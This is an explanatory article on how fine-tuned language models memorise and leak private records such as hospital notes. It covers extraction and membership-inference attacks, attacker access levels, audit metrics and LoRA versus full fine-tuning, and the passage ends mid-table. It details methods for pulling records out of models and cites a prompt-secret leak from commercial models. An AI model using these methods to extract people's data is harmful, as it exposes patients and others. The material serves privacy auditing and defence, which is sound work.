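# Memorisation and leakage of private records in fine-tuned language models

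## Fine-tuning on private records and the ways they can leak

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, known as the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of text. The base model has usually learned from a large share of the public web, and fine-tuning adapts it to one organisation's vocabulary, formats and tasks. Much of the text that organisations use for this is confidential. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) lists healthcare, finance, customer support and internal company data as areas where the practice is growing. The finished model can reproduce some of these records. A hospital that keeps its notes behind passwords and audit logs could therefore expose some of them by offering a chatbot trained on them to all its staff, or to the public.

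Leakage through a fine-tuned model differs from ordinary mishandling of data. A doctor who pastes a patient's file into a chat service that the hospital has not approved discloses the file at that moment, whether or not anyone ever trains a model on it. A fine-tuned model can leak records that never left the hospital's servers, because training on them changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the disclosure would still have happened if the developers had left the record out of training.

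### What a training step does to one note

Take an invented discharge note:

> Patient: Ottoline Vashkevar, 61. Fell at home 3 March. Blood pressure stable. Naltrexone for alcohol dependence. Lives with sister.

Software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Blood" and "pressure" are common enough to have a token each. The surname is rare, so the software splits it into pieces such as "Vash", "kev" and "ar". At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To generate text, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats.

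Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, added up over the text:

L(θ) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and θ are the weights. If the model gives "pressure" a probability of 0.9 after "Blood", the loss for that word is about 0.1. If the three pieces of the surname get probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole name has a probability of 1 in 100 million and a loss of 18.4.

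The training software then changes every weight slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L

The gradient, ∇L, measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In practice the gradient is an average over a batch of records, and training usually makes several passes, called epochs, over the whole dataset. Standard training does not limit how far a single record can move the weights, and differential privacy adds such a limit.

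Learning to predict "pressure" is ordinary learning, since thousands of notes push the weights the same way. Nothing in the other notes makes "Vashkevar" likely, so training can lower its loss of 18.4 only by changing the weights so that this context yields this name, which means the model has stored the name. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Very large datasets keep models well short of that on average, but the average is weak evidence about whether a model has memorised one rare string.

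Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested the mechanism on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, or weights. They invented files on job applicants and trained the models to give each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule computed from details in the file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few epochs and had memorised almost nothing by the point where a careful developer would stop training. When the rule was too hard to find, the models instead linked each number to the applicant's name and ID. Surnames and phone numbers in real records nearly always belong to this second case, because the model can't find a rule that predicts them.

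Owners want a fine-tuned model to retain some of its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) sort the retained content into beneficial (clinical guidelines), uninformative (stock disclaimers) and harmful (patient details). Training does not separate these categories, because learning a surname reduces the loss just as much as learning a drug dose.

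Researchers first extracted training data from models trained from scratch, rather than fine-tuned ones. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of the energy company Enron. Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted more than 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages.

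### Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In continued pretraining, developers feed whole documents to the base model and score its prediction of every token. Developers used this method to build medical models such as Meditron and Me-LLaMA. If the training data includes a discharge note, any surname in it counts towards the loss like any other word.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired answers, such as a discharge note and the follow-up plan "Refer to alcohol service, review in two weeks." Developers often compute the loss on the answer alone, so a surname that appears only in the note contributes nothing to it directly. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries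 held by a Munich university hospital. Although personal names appeared only in the inputs, the model's loss on those names moved substantially closer to zero. The names were still hard to extract. When the researchers supplied the 50 tokens before each name and took the likeliest continuation, they recovered one name from the fine-tuned model and one from the base model.

Both forms can update every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method that is now common. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion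 parameters, the method cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The fine-tuned model can still absorb private records when the base model is frozen, because the gradient from the discharge note updates B and A. Noor et al. and Szep et al. both trained their models with LoRA or a close variant, so the leaks they report come through these small added matrices.

### Why organisations do not just let the model look records up

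Instead of fine-tuning a model on its records, the organisation can leave them in a database, search it when a question comes in, and place the relevant passages in the model's prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, lets the database check each user's permissions, and makes deleted records unavailable to the model.

Look-up supplies facts, but organisations often want a skill, such as writing a plan the way the orthopaedics department writes it or pulling five fields out of a pathology report. Fine-tuning is good at this. In the Munich study, a score for how closely the generated plans matched the doctors' own rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.40 to 0.74 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues cite gains of up to 30% on extracting clinical information and 20% on diagnosis from adapting models to medicine. However, these comparisons are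 with unmodified models, not with models that can look things up, so they show that the models needed help with these tasks but not that the help had to go into the weights.

Look-up can also leak private records. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who requests only harmless outputs from a model with a secret number in its prompt, and learns to infer the number from the traces it leaves in them. The attack reconstructed two-digit secrets every time on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, despite instructions to keep the number secret. This exposure lasts only while the record is in the prompt, whereas a record in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

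### Four kinds of leak

Exact reproduction is the easiest kind of leak to recognise. For example, someone types "Patient: Ottoline Vashkevar, 61. Fell at home" and the model completes the record with "3 March. Blood pressure stable. Naltrexone for alcohol dependence." The copied part can be much shorter. Noor and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the right email address or phone number appears anywhere in the output.

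A close paraphrase keeps the content but changes the wording, as in "Ms Vashkevar, aged 61, had a fall at her house on 3 March; her blood pressure was steady and she takes naltrexone for a dependence on alcohol." A search for long copied strings would miss this. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many potentially memorised passages when they counted approximate and same-meaning overlap as well as exact matches.

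Semantic leakage reveals a fact from a record without following its wording. Asked whether Ottoline Vashkevar has a drinking problem, for example, the model answers that she takes medication for one. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this "idea memorisation" and counts it separately from verbatim copies and paraphrases. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested for it by adding a made-up drug name to the records of fabricated patients and fine-tuning models on those records. They then probed each model twice, once with the record cut off just before the drug name and once with a question about what the patient takes. The drug exists nowhere else, so a model that assigns it a high probability almost certainly learned it from the records.

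A model can leak personal details even when its training data contains only paraphrases of the original records. *Hubble* (2025) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies. A multiple-choice attack that supplied the original surrounding text still picked out the right personal details 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on the original wording. The biographies were part of pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few thousand notes may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that rewording records is enough to protect the facts in them. Suppressing exact copies may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a mild setting of one such defence reduced verbatim output from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being identical rose from 0.307 to 0.356.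 The measure cannot distinguish a leak from an innocent resemblance, so the rise is only a possible sign of leakage.

Membership inference tests whether a record that the attacker already has, or can guess closely, was in the training data. It doesn't reveal any text, but if the model comes from an addiction clinic, learning that Ottoline Vashkevar's record was in the training data comes close to revealing a diagnosis. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a common version of the test, which compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. If fine-tuning has made a note much more probable, the note may have been in the training set. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that a model that has merely learned the task well will also assign higher probability than a generic reference model to records it never trained on. For example, training on ten thousand discharge notes makes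 any other discharge note more probable.

Membership inference and extraction both rely on the model's probabilities, but membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "Vashkevar" from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, the surname's loss drops from 18.4 to 9.2, a large change that a membership test could well detect. But someone sampling continuations of "Patient: Ottoline" would still need about 10,000 attempts to see the surname. Noor and colleagues start from the point that evidence that a record influenced a model is not evidence that anyone can extract it.

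### Who could exploit them

How much private information someone with chat access can extract from a model depends heavily on what they already know. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) separates three cases: the attacker has the exact words that precede the secret, has only the name of the person it concerns, or has nothing and makes a generic request, such as for some phone numbers. Many audits assume the first case. Szep and colleagues defend it as a worst case in which the attacker holds part of the training data, for example in anonymised form. That is a lot to assume about a stranger, but it is quite realistic for a former employee or a researcher who once received the redacted files.

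Some services also return token probabilities, which can let an attacker infer a secret without the model ever outputting it. The attacker can write out the note with fifty different diagnoses and see which version the model assigns the highest probability. The probabilities also reduce membership tests to simple arithmetic. *CTIGuardian* (2025), on leaks from models fine-tuned on sensitive data, assumes an attacker who can compute the full distribution over next tokens. Researchers tend to call this "black-box" access, but they use the same term for plain chat access, so the label alone does not show how strong an attacker a study assumed.

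Anyone who holds the weights can query the model without limit, with no filter on the output and no log for the owner to inspect, and can usually compare it with the base model. An organisation that publishes only its LoRA matrices gives the same access to everyone who can download the base model. Auditors sometimes have even more access. The main measure in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues requires a second model trained on the other half of the same private data, which no outsider would have, so an auditor may detect a leak that an attacker could not find.

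The last attacker has no access to the model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its notes, use it to generate thousands of synthetic ones, and release those for research while keeping the model private. Outsiders can then read and search the synthetic notes, but they cannot steer the model towards Ottoline Vashkevar with a well-chosen opening. This attacker is the weakest of the four but may still learn something about her. Her name might appear in a synthetic note, and Zhao and colleagues caution that synthetic text is not inherently private, since it may contain detectable signs of which records were used in training.

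## How memorisation is measured

The owner of a fine-tuned model usually still has the training records, so the simplest audit is to give the model the start of a record and check whether it writes the rest. The score depends on how much of the record the auditor supplies and how closely the output has to match. The score means little unless the auditor also runs the same test on text the model never trained on.

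### Copied and nearly copied text

The standard definition comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Suppose the training data contains a prefix of k tokens followed by a suffix. The suffix is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given the prefix, produces the suffix exactly when the software always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). If the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies this to fine-tuning data after every epoch:

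extraction rate = 100 × (number of extractable suffixes) / (number of records)

Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could complete suffixes of 50 tokens, or about 25 English words. The completion rate depended heavily on the length of the prefix. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the suffixes with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token one. A low rate with short prefixes may therefore mean only that an attacker needs more of the record to extract the rest.

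Adding other text to the prompt also changes the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by placing a retrieved document before passages from web pages. The added document made some passages harder to extract and others easier, while a large group stayed extractable with or without it. An audit that uses only the opening of each record as a prompt could therefore miss leaks in a chatbot that adds retrieved documents to its prompts.

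Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) instead asks how many attempts an attacker would need. Let q be the probability that the model writes the exact suffix in one attempt, which is the product of its token probabilities. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chance of P, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out, the attacker needs

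n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of generating the name "Vashkevar" on each attempt, about 30,000 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test that uses greedy decoding would record no extraction.

Other measures search longer outputs for copied runs. Li and colleagues gave medical models the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training document, let them write up to 500 more, and looked for runs of 30 or 50 consecutive tokens that matched the training text. As a share of the output, such a measure is

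match share = (output tokens inside a matching run of at least 30) / (all output tokens)

Some studies count the outputs that contain at least one such run, which can give a much higher figure for the same text. With either method, a phone number or a diagnosis is too short to be counted by itself.

ROUGE-L allows for gaps and small changes. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and in its balanced form scores

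ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in the record + words in the output)

ROUGE-L measures wording, so an auditor looking for disclosed facts needs a different measure. For the record "Naltrexone for alcohol dependence", the output "takes naltrexone for a dependence on alcohol" shares three words in order and scores 6/11, or 0.55. The output "Naltrexone for opioid dependence" scores 6/8, or 0.75, although its diagnosis is wrong. Savine lists alternatives such as searching for set keywords or asking another language model whether one text rewords the other.

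### Why a match alone proves little

A model can complete a training record that it has not memorised if the text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model that had trained on the source passages and to a GPT-2 model of similar size that had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-Neo completed 40% of them correctly, and GPT-2 about 6%. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Clinical notes are full of such text, for example "No known drug allergies."

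In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use an extreme example to show how copying from the prompt can be mistaken for memorisation. They put passages into the prompt of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, and asked it to repeat them word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages that postdated its training. An auditor who tested only the training passages could have reported 70% extraction.

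One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues found that this method can count a sentence as memorised even when the model could not have seen it in training. When they applied a slightly relaxed version to Llama 2 13B, it counted as memorised both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

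Their remedy is a matched comparison. The auditor collects control passages that the model never trained on, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length, and runs the identical test on them. If there are N controls, each training passage gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p-value means that hardly any unseen passage was as easy for the model to produce. With 5,000 controls and a tolerance of one false alarm in 1,000, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. For the base version of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the threshold was a probability of 0.95 for a 10-token suffix and about 9 in a million for a 50-token suffix. The threshold is much lower for the longer suffix because capable models can often guess ten tokens of ordinary prose but almost never fifty.

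The greedy test also counted some ordinary prediction as memorisation. The model completed 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data, but the false-positive rate on the controls was 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The larger share of false positives for short suffixes is a problem for audits of private records, where the secret is often a three-token surname. However, a rare surname is much harder to guess than three tokens of prose, and an auditor can measure the difference by testing the names of patients whose notes were not used in training.

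Text that clears the threshold may still be impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the control. Passages covering 68.5% of the book cleared the threshold, but only 12.3% of the book was recoverable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. A passage that fails the threshold may still be memorised, since another prompt might elicit it.

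### Three controls

The easiest control for a fine-tuned model is to give its base model the same prompts. This shows whether the model could already produce the text before fine-tuning, either from public sources or by guessing. Li and colleagues measured a 30-token match ratio of 11.33% for a medical version of Llama 3 on clinical guidelines, but the unmodified Llama 3 scored 5.77%. On abstracts of medical papers, another medical model scored 0.50% and its Llama 2 base 0.51%, so the matches were no evidence that the model had memorised text from its medical training. The Munich audit also found no net gain, since the fine-tuned model and its base each produced one name.

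Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model cannot show whether fine-tuning taught it individual records or only the organisation's stock phrases. Li and colleagues read 400 of the 50-token matches from the guidelines and found that 192 were the same disclaimer. A model that learns such a disclaimer during fine-tuning will score higher on memorisation than its base model without revealing anything about any one document.

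An auditor holds some comparable records out of training and tests the fine-tuned model on both sets. If the model completes a held-out patient's note as often as a training patient's, the matches come from shared phrasing and general skill. The two sets must not overlap, which is difficult to ensure in a hospital where doctors paste old notes into new ones. Splitting the data by patient is safer than splitting it by note. Cooper and colleagues traced their single false positive at 50 tokens to a control passage whose text had been in the training data. Such overlap inflates the control score and hides some real memorisation.

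A held-out set gives an average for the whole dataset. To find out whether one particular record caused an output, the auditor has to retrain without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a record x as

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

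"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" measures memorisation of a document as the difference in accuracy between models trained with it and models trained without it, where accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly. The paper used 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. One news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Two articles from a template about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn the wording from the many near-copies in the dataset.

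Comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it rules out the other records as the source of what the model reproduces, but it can understate the risk to a patient who appears in several records. If Ottoline Vashkevar has five notes in the dataset and the auditor removes one, the model can still learn her name from the other four. The removed note then gets a low memorisation score, although the model could still disclose her name. An audit meant to protect patients should remove everything about one patient at a time.

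Most owners cannot afford hundreds of training runs. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained only two models, one on each half of the data. This is cheaper, but two models cannot average out the randomness of training, so the result for any single record is less certain.

A canary has a comparison built in. The auditor plants an invented secret, such as a six-digit code, and ranks every possible code by the probability that the model gives it. The measure, which Savine describes, is

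exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

With a million possible codes, a planted code has an exposure of 19.9 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks halfway down the list. Auditors who can see only a model's synthetic text need differently designed canaries.

### Membership tests and their scores

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes membership inference as a game. The attacker receives either a training record or a fresh one, chosen by coin toss, then queries the model and guesses which it is. The simplest attack guesses "training record" whenever the model's loss on the record is below some threshold. For each threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags.

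The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises all the thresholds in one number:

AUC = probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside

An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 means an attack does no better than guessing which records were in the training data, and 1 means it is perfect. AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, so much of it comes from thresholds that no attacker would use, such as those that wrongly flag more than half of the records outside the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. They recommend reporting the true-positive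 rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, where this attack identified no training images.

The simple attack fails because bland text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Adjusting the threshold to each record helps a great deal, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also points out. The likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues does this by training extra models with and without the record x, and comparing how well each group explains the loss on the model under attack:

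Λ = p(observed loss | trained with x) / p(observed loss | trained without x)

The choice of tokens to score also matters. A three-token surname barely affects the average loss on a long note, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score only the sensitive words.

A membership inference attack can correctly identify a text as training data even when the text is very hard to extract from the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood ratio attack on a 140-million-parameter model trained from scratch on web text. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were training data. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

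A poorly chosen control set can also easily make a membership test's results misleading. Hayes and colleagues note that several earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 when their control set was text written after the model was trained. Newer text differs in topic and vocabulary, so a test can separate it from the training text without detecting any memorisation. A hospital that trained on notes from one year and held out notes from the next would run the same risk.

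Synthetic text makes a worse control than real held-out records, though it is convenient when they are scarce. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, ran five membership tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B. With human-written Wikipedia text as the control, the simple loss test had an AUC of 0.66. The AUC fell to 0.20 with continuations written by Llama 3.1 and to 0.39 with text from GPT-3.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the test usually ranked the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training data. This happens because language models write by choosing probable tokens, which the test treats as a sign of training data. A hospital that used generated notes as its control could see a low AUC and wrongly conclude that its model leaks nothing.

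One test divides the loss by the compressed length of the text. Its AUC mostly stayed above 0.5, and Naseh and Mireshghallah consider it more robust. But its AUC rose from 0.62 with human-written controls to 0.96 with controls generated by Llama 2. This looks like the same distortion in the other direction, since it makes a weak test appear almost perfect.

Attackers might also use membership tests to pick out the right answer from several that a model generates. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, found that this has little advantage over picking the most probable answer. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the openings of 1,000 passages from its training data and generated 20 continuations of each. The most probable continuation was correct about 51% of the time, and none of the ten membership scores they tried, all more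 elaborate, did noticeably better. The scores were somewhat more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was correct, and the best raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.879.

Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on Enron emails, then prompted them with the text before a phone number. The models completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that had appeared in only one training email. The probability a model assigned to a number separated correct from incorrect completions with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913, and no other test was consistently better. An attacker who can see token probabilities could therefore often tell which numbers are real. The extraction rates should be compared with the base models' rates, because the Enron emails have long been public and may already have been in the base models' training data.

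### A worked audit

Suppose that a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 discharge notes, one per patient, and keeps the notes of 2,000 other patients out of training. The auditor takes 2,000 of the training notes and all the held-out ones, supplies the first 50 tokens of each, and counts a match when the model writes the next 30 exactly. These are the invented results:

| | 2,000 training notes | 2,000 held-out notes |
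|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 120 matches (6.0%) | 80 matches (4.0%) |
| Base model | 16 matches (0.8%) | 10 matches (0.5%) |
| Added by fine-tuning | 5.2 points | 3.5 points |

The raw extraction rate is 6%. Fine-tuning accounts for 5.2 points of it, but it also added 3.5 points on notes that the model never trained on, because the model had learned the hospital's standard phrases. The leakage left after subtraction is

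(6.0 − 0.8) − (4.0 − 0.5) = 1.7 percentage points

That is about 34 of the 2,000 notes, or 170 of the full 10,000. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true share could be between 0.3% and 3.1%. The subtraction also doesn't show which 34 of the 120 matching notes the model memorised.

Now the auditor runs a membership test on the same 4,000 notes. Suppose that the 34 memorised notes score higher than every held-out note, while the other 1,966 training notes score just like the held-out ones. A memorised note then wins every comparison with a held-out note, and an ordinary one wins half:

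AUC = 0.017 × 1 + 0.983 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51

The model leaks some training records even though it looks safe by this average. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 2 held-out notes, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags all 34 memorised notes and about 2 ordinary training notes. The true-positive rate is then 1.8%, which is 18 times what guessing would achieve. An attacker using that threshold on these notes would name 38 people as patients in the training data and be right about 36 of them.

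## What makes a model memorise its fine-tuning records

During fine-tuning, developers usually save several versions of the model and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out records or the best task score. This practice, known as early stopping, guards against overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new text. It protects much less against memorisation, because a model can store particular records while it is still improving on new ones.

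### Training time

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed fully fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on public datasets, including news articles and biomedical abstracts. Each run used at most 5,000 samples and eight epochs. After every epoch, they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training sample and checked whether it wrote the next 20 exactly. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the held-out loss or the task score reached its best value. Model versions chosen for their task score had memorised less than those chosen for their held-out loss, but neither selection rule stopped training before memorisation rose.

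A model can memorise private details while its loss on held-out notes is still falling, probably because that loss is an average. It falls as the model gets better at predicting phrases that many notes share, and memorising one training patient's surname hardly changes it.

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on Wikipedia text and tested it with a membership inference attack. The attack's AUC rose as training went on and was already 0.79 after five epochs, when the held-out loss showed no overfitting. Stopping early therefore limits memorisation but does not prevent it.

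How developers pack records into training sequences may matter as much as the number of epochs. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining records into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens "dramatically reduced memorization" under LoRA, leaving too little for the researchers to evaluate their defence. With records of 200 tokens, this would cut weight updates per epoch roughly tenfold, which may explain the effect. In the same experiments, 20 epochs of LoRA training still produced substantial memorisation.

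### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it has less room to store individual records. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, tested whether it also leaks less. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers from 2023, which appeared years after GPT-2 was trained. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model with no prompt beyond a start marker, and used plagiarism-detection software to find copies, paraphrases and reused ideas. Copying and paraphrasing increased with model size under full fine-tuning, while all three kinds of reuse stayed near zero at every size under LoRA.

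Wang and Li also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on conversations between patients and doctors, and scored how similar in meaning each output was to the closest training text. They treated 0.8 as strong similarity. With 10,000 training conversations, the median score was about 0.7 after full fine-tuning, while no output of the LoRA model reached 0.8. When they applied LoRA to Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five outputs reached 0.8. They did not fully fine-tune any Llama model, so their direct comparison of the two methods covers only GPT-2.

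Hou and colleagues compared the methods with membership tests instead. They also included prompt-based methods, which leave all the model's weights alone and train a few artificial tokens that the software places before every input. For Llama 2 7B, their prompt tuning trained eight such tokens, or about 33,000 numbers, against about 8.4 million for LoRA. These are the AUCs of the simple loss attack after five epochs on Wikipedia text:

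| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.9999 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The AUC for prompt tuning stayed at chance level, and on this dataset prompt tuning also predicted held-out text slightly better than LoRA did. On a second dataset, where the model had to turn structured facts into sentences, LoRA predicted held-out text better and the AUC for prompt tuning rose to 0.58. Prompt-based methods may therefore suit tasks that the base model can nearly do already, but they can still leak training records.

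Savine found clear traces of training data with even smaller LoRA matrices. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on about 3,000 short public texts about drug side effects. The attack compared each text's probability under the fine-tuned and base models. Rank-1 LoRA applied to one type of matrix trained only 262,144 numbers, yet the attack reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.80.

Different measures explain much of the disagreement. Wang and Li's attacker knows nothing about any record and reads whatever the model writes, whereas a membership attacker already holds the record and can succeed where extraction fails. An attacker with the right prefix, like the one who extracted phone numbers from Al Sahili and colleagues' LoRA models, falls between the two. A hospital could reasonably expect LoRA to make accidental disclosure to ordinary users rarer, but it could not reasonably rely on LoRA to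 stop someone who holds redacted notes.

The measure can't explain everything, since the loss attack's score on LoRA models ranged from chance to 0.79 within Hou and colleagues' table. They suggest that LoRA needs a larger model before it memorises this kind of text. The learning rate may also matter. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning is. Both Hou and colleagues and Wang and Li gave the two methods the same learning rate, although developers often set a higher one for LoRA, so their LoRA models may have learned less from the data.

 

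In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They set the learning rate for LoRA four times as high as for full fine-tuning. When they supplied the first and last 25 tokens of 100-token passages, the LoRA version reproduced 0.72% of the passages exactly and the fully fine-tuned version 0.41%. However, they recovered more email addresses from the fully fine-tuned version (6.3%) than from the LoRA version (4.6%). LoRA's advantage in the GPT-2 experiments is therefore not a general rule.

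Developers who use LoRA also choose which matrices to adapt. In a model's attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. At rank 1, Savine measured AUCs of 0.80 for the value matrices, 0.77 for the output matrices, and 0.68 each for the query and key matrices. Adapting the value and output matrices also tends to give the best task performance, so avoiding them usually makes the model worse at its task.

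*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that LoRA can store more new facts at higher ranks, but that each rank has a limit. In Savine's experiment, the AUC for the value matrices rose only from 0.80 at rank 1 to 0.83 at rank 4, and with all four matrix types adapted it levelled off at around rank 50. Szep and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 64 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and extracted 40 names both times, although the number of distinct names rose from 17 to 23. A low rank limits how much a model can store in total, but one patient's name takes up very little of that capacity.

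### Names the task never asks for

Szep and colleagues examined whether a model learns personal details, such as patients' names, that appear in its fine-tuning inputs but never in the desired answers. The tasks were to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, fill in five fields about a tumour from 2,553 pathology reports, and sort about 30,000 synthetic financial documents into 52 types.

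Their main test, the true-prefix attack, supplied the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether greedy decoding produced the name within the next 25. A stronger version also supplied the name's first letter, which an attacker might have if a redacted letter refers to "Mrs V." These are the numbers of names extracted with the discharge summaries:

| Model | Prefix only: base → fine-tuned | With first letter: base → fine-tuned |
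|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 |

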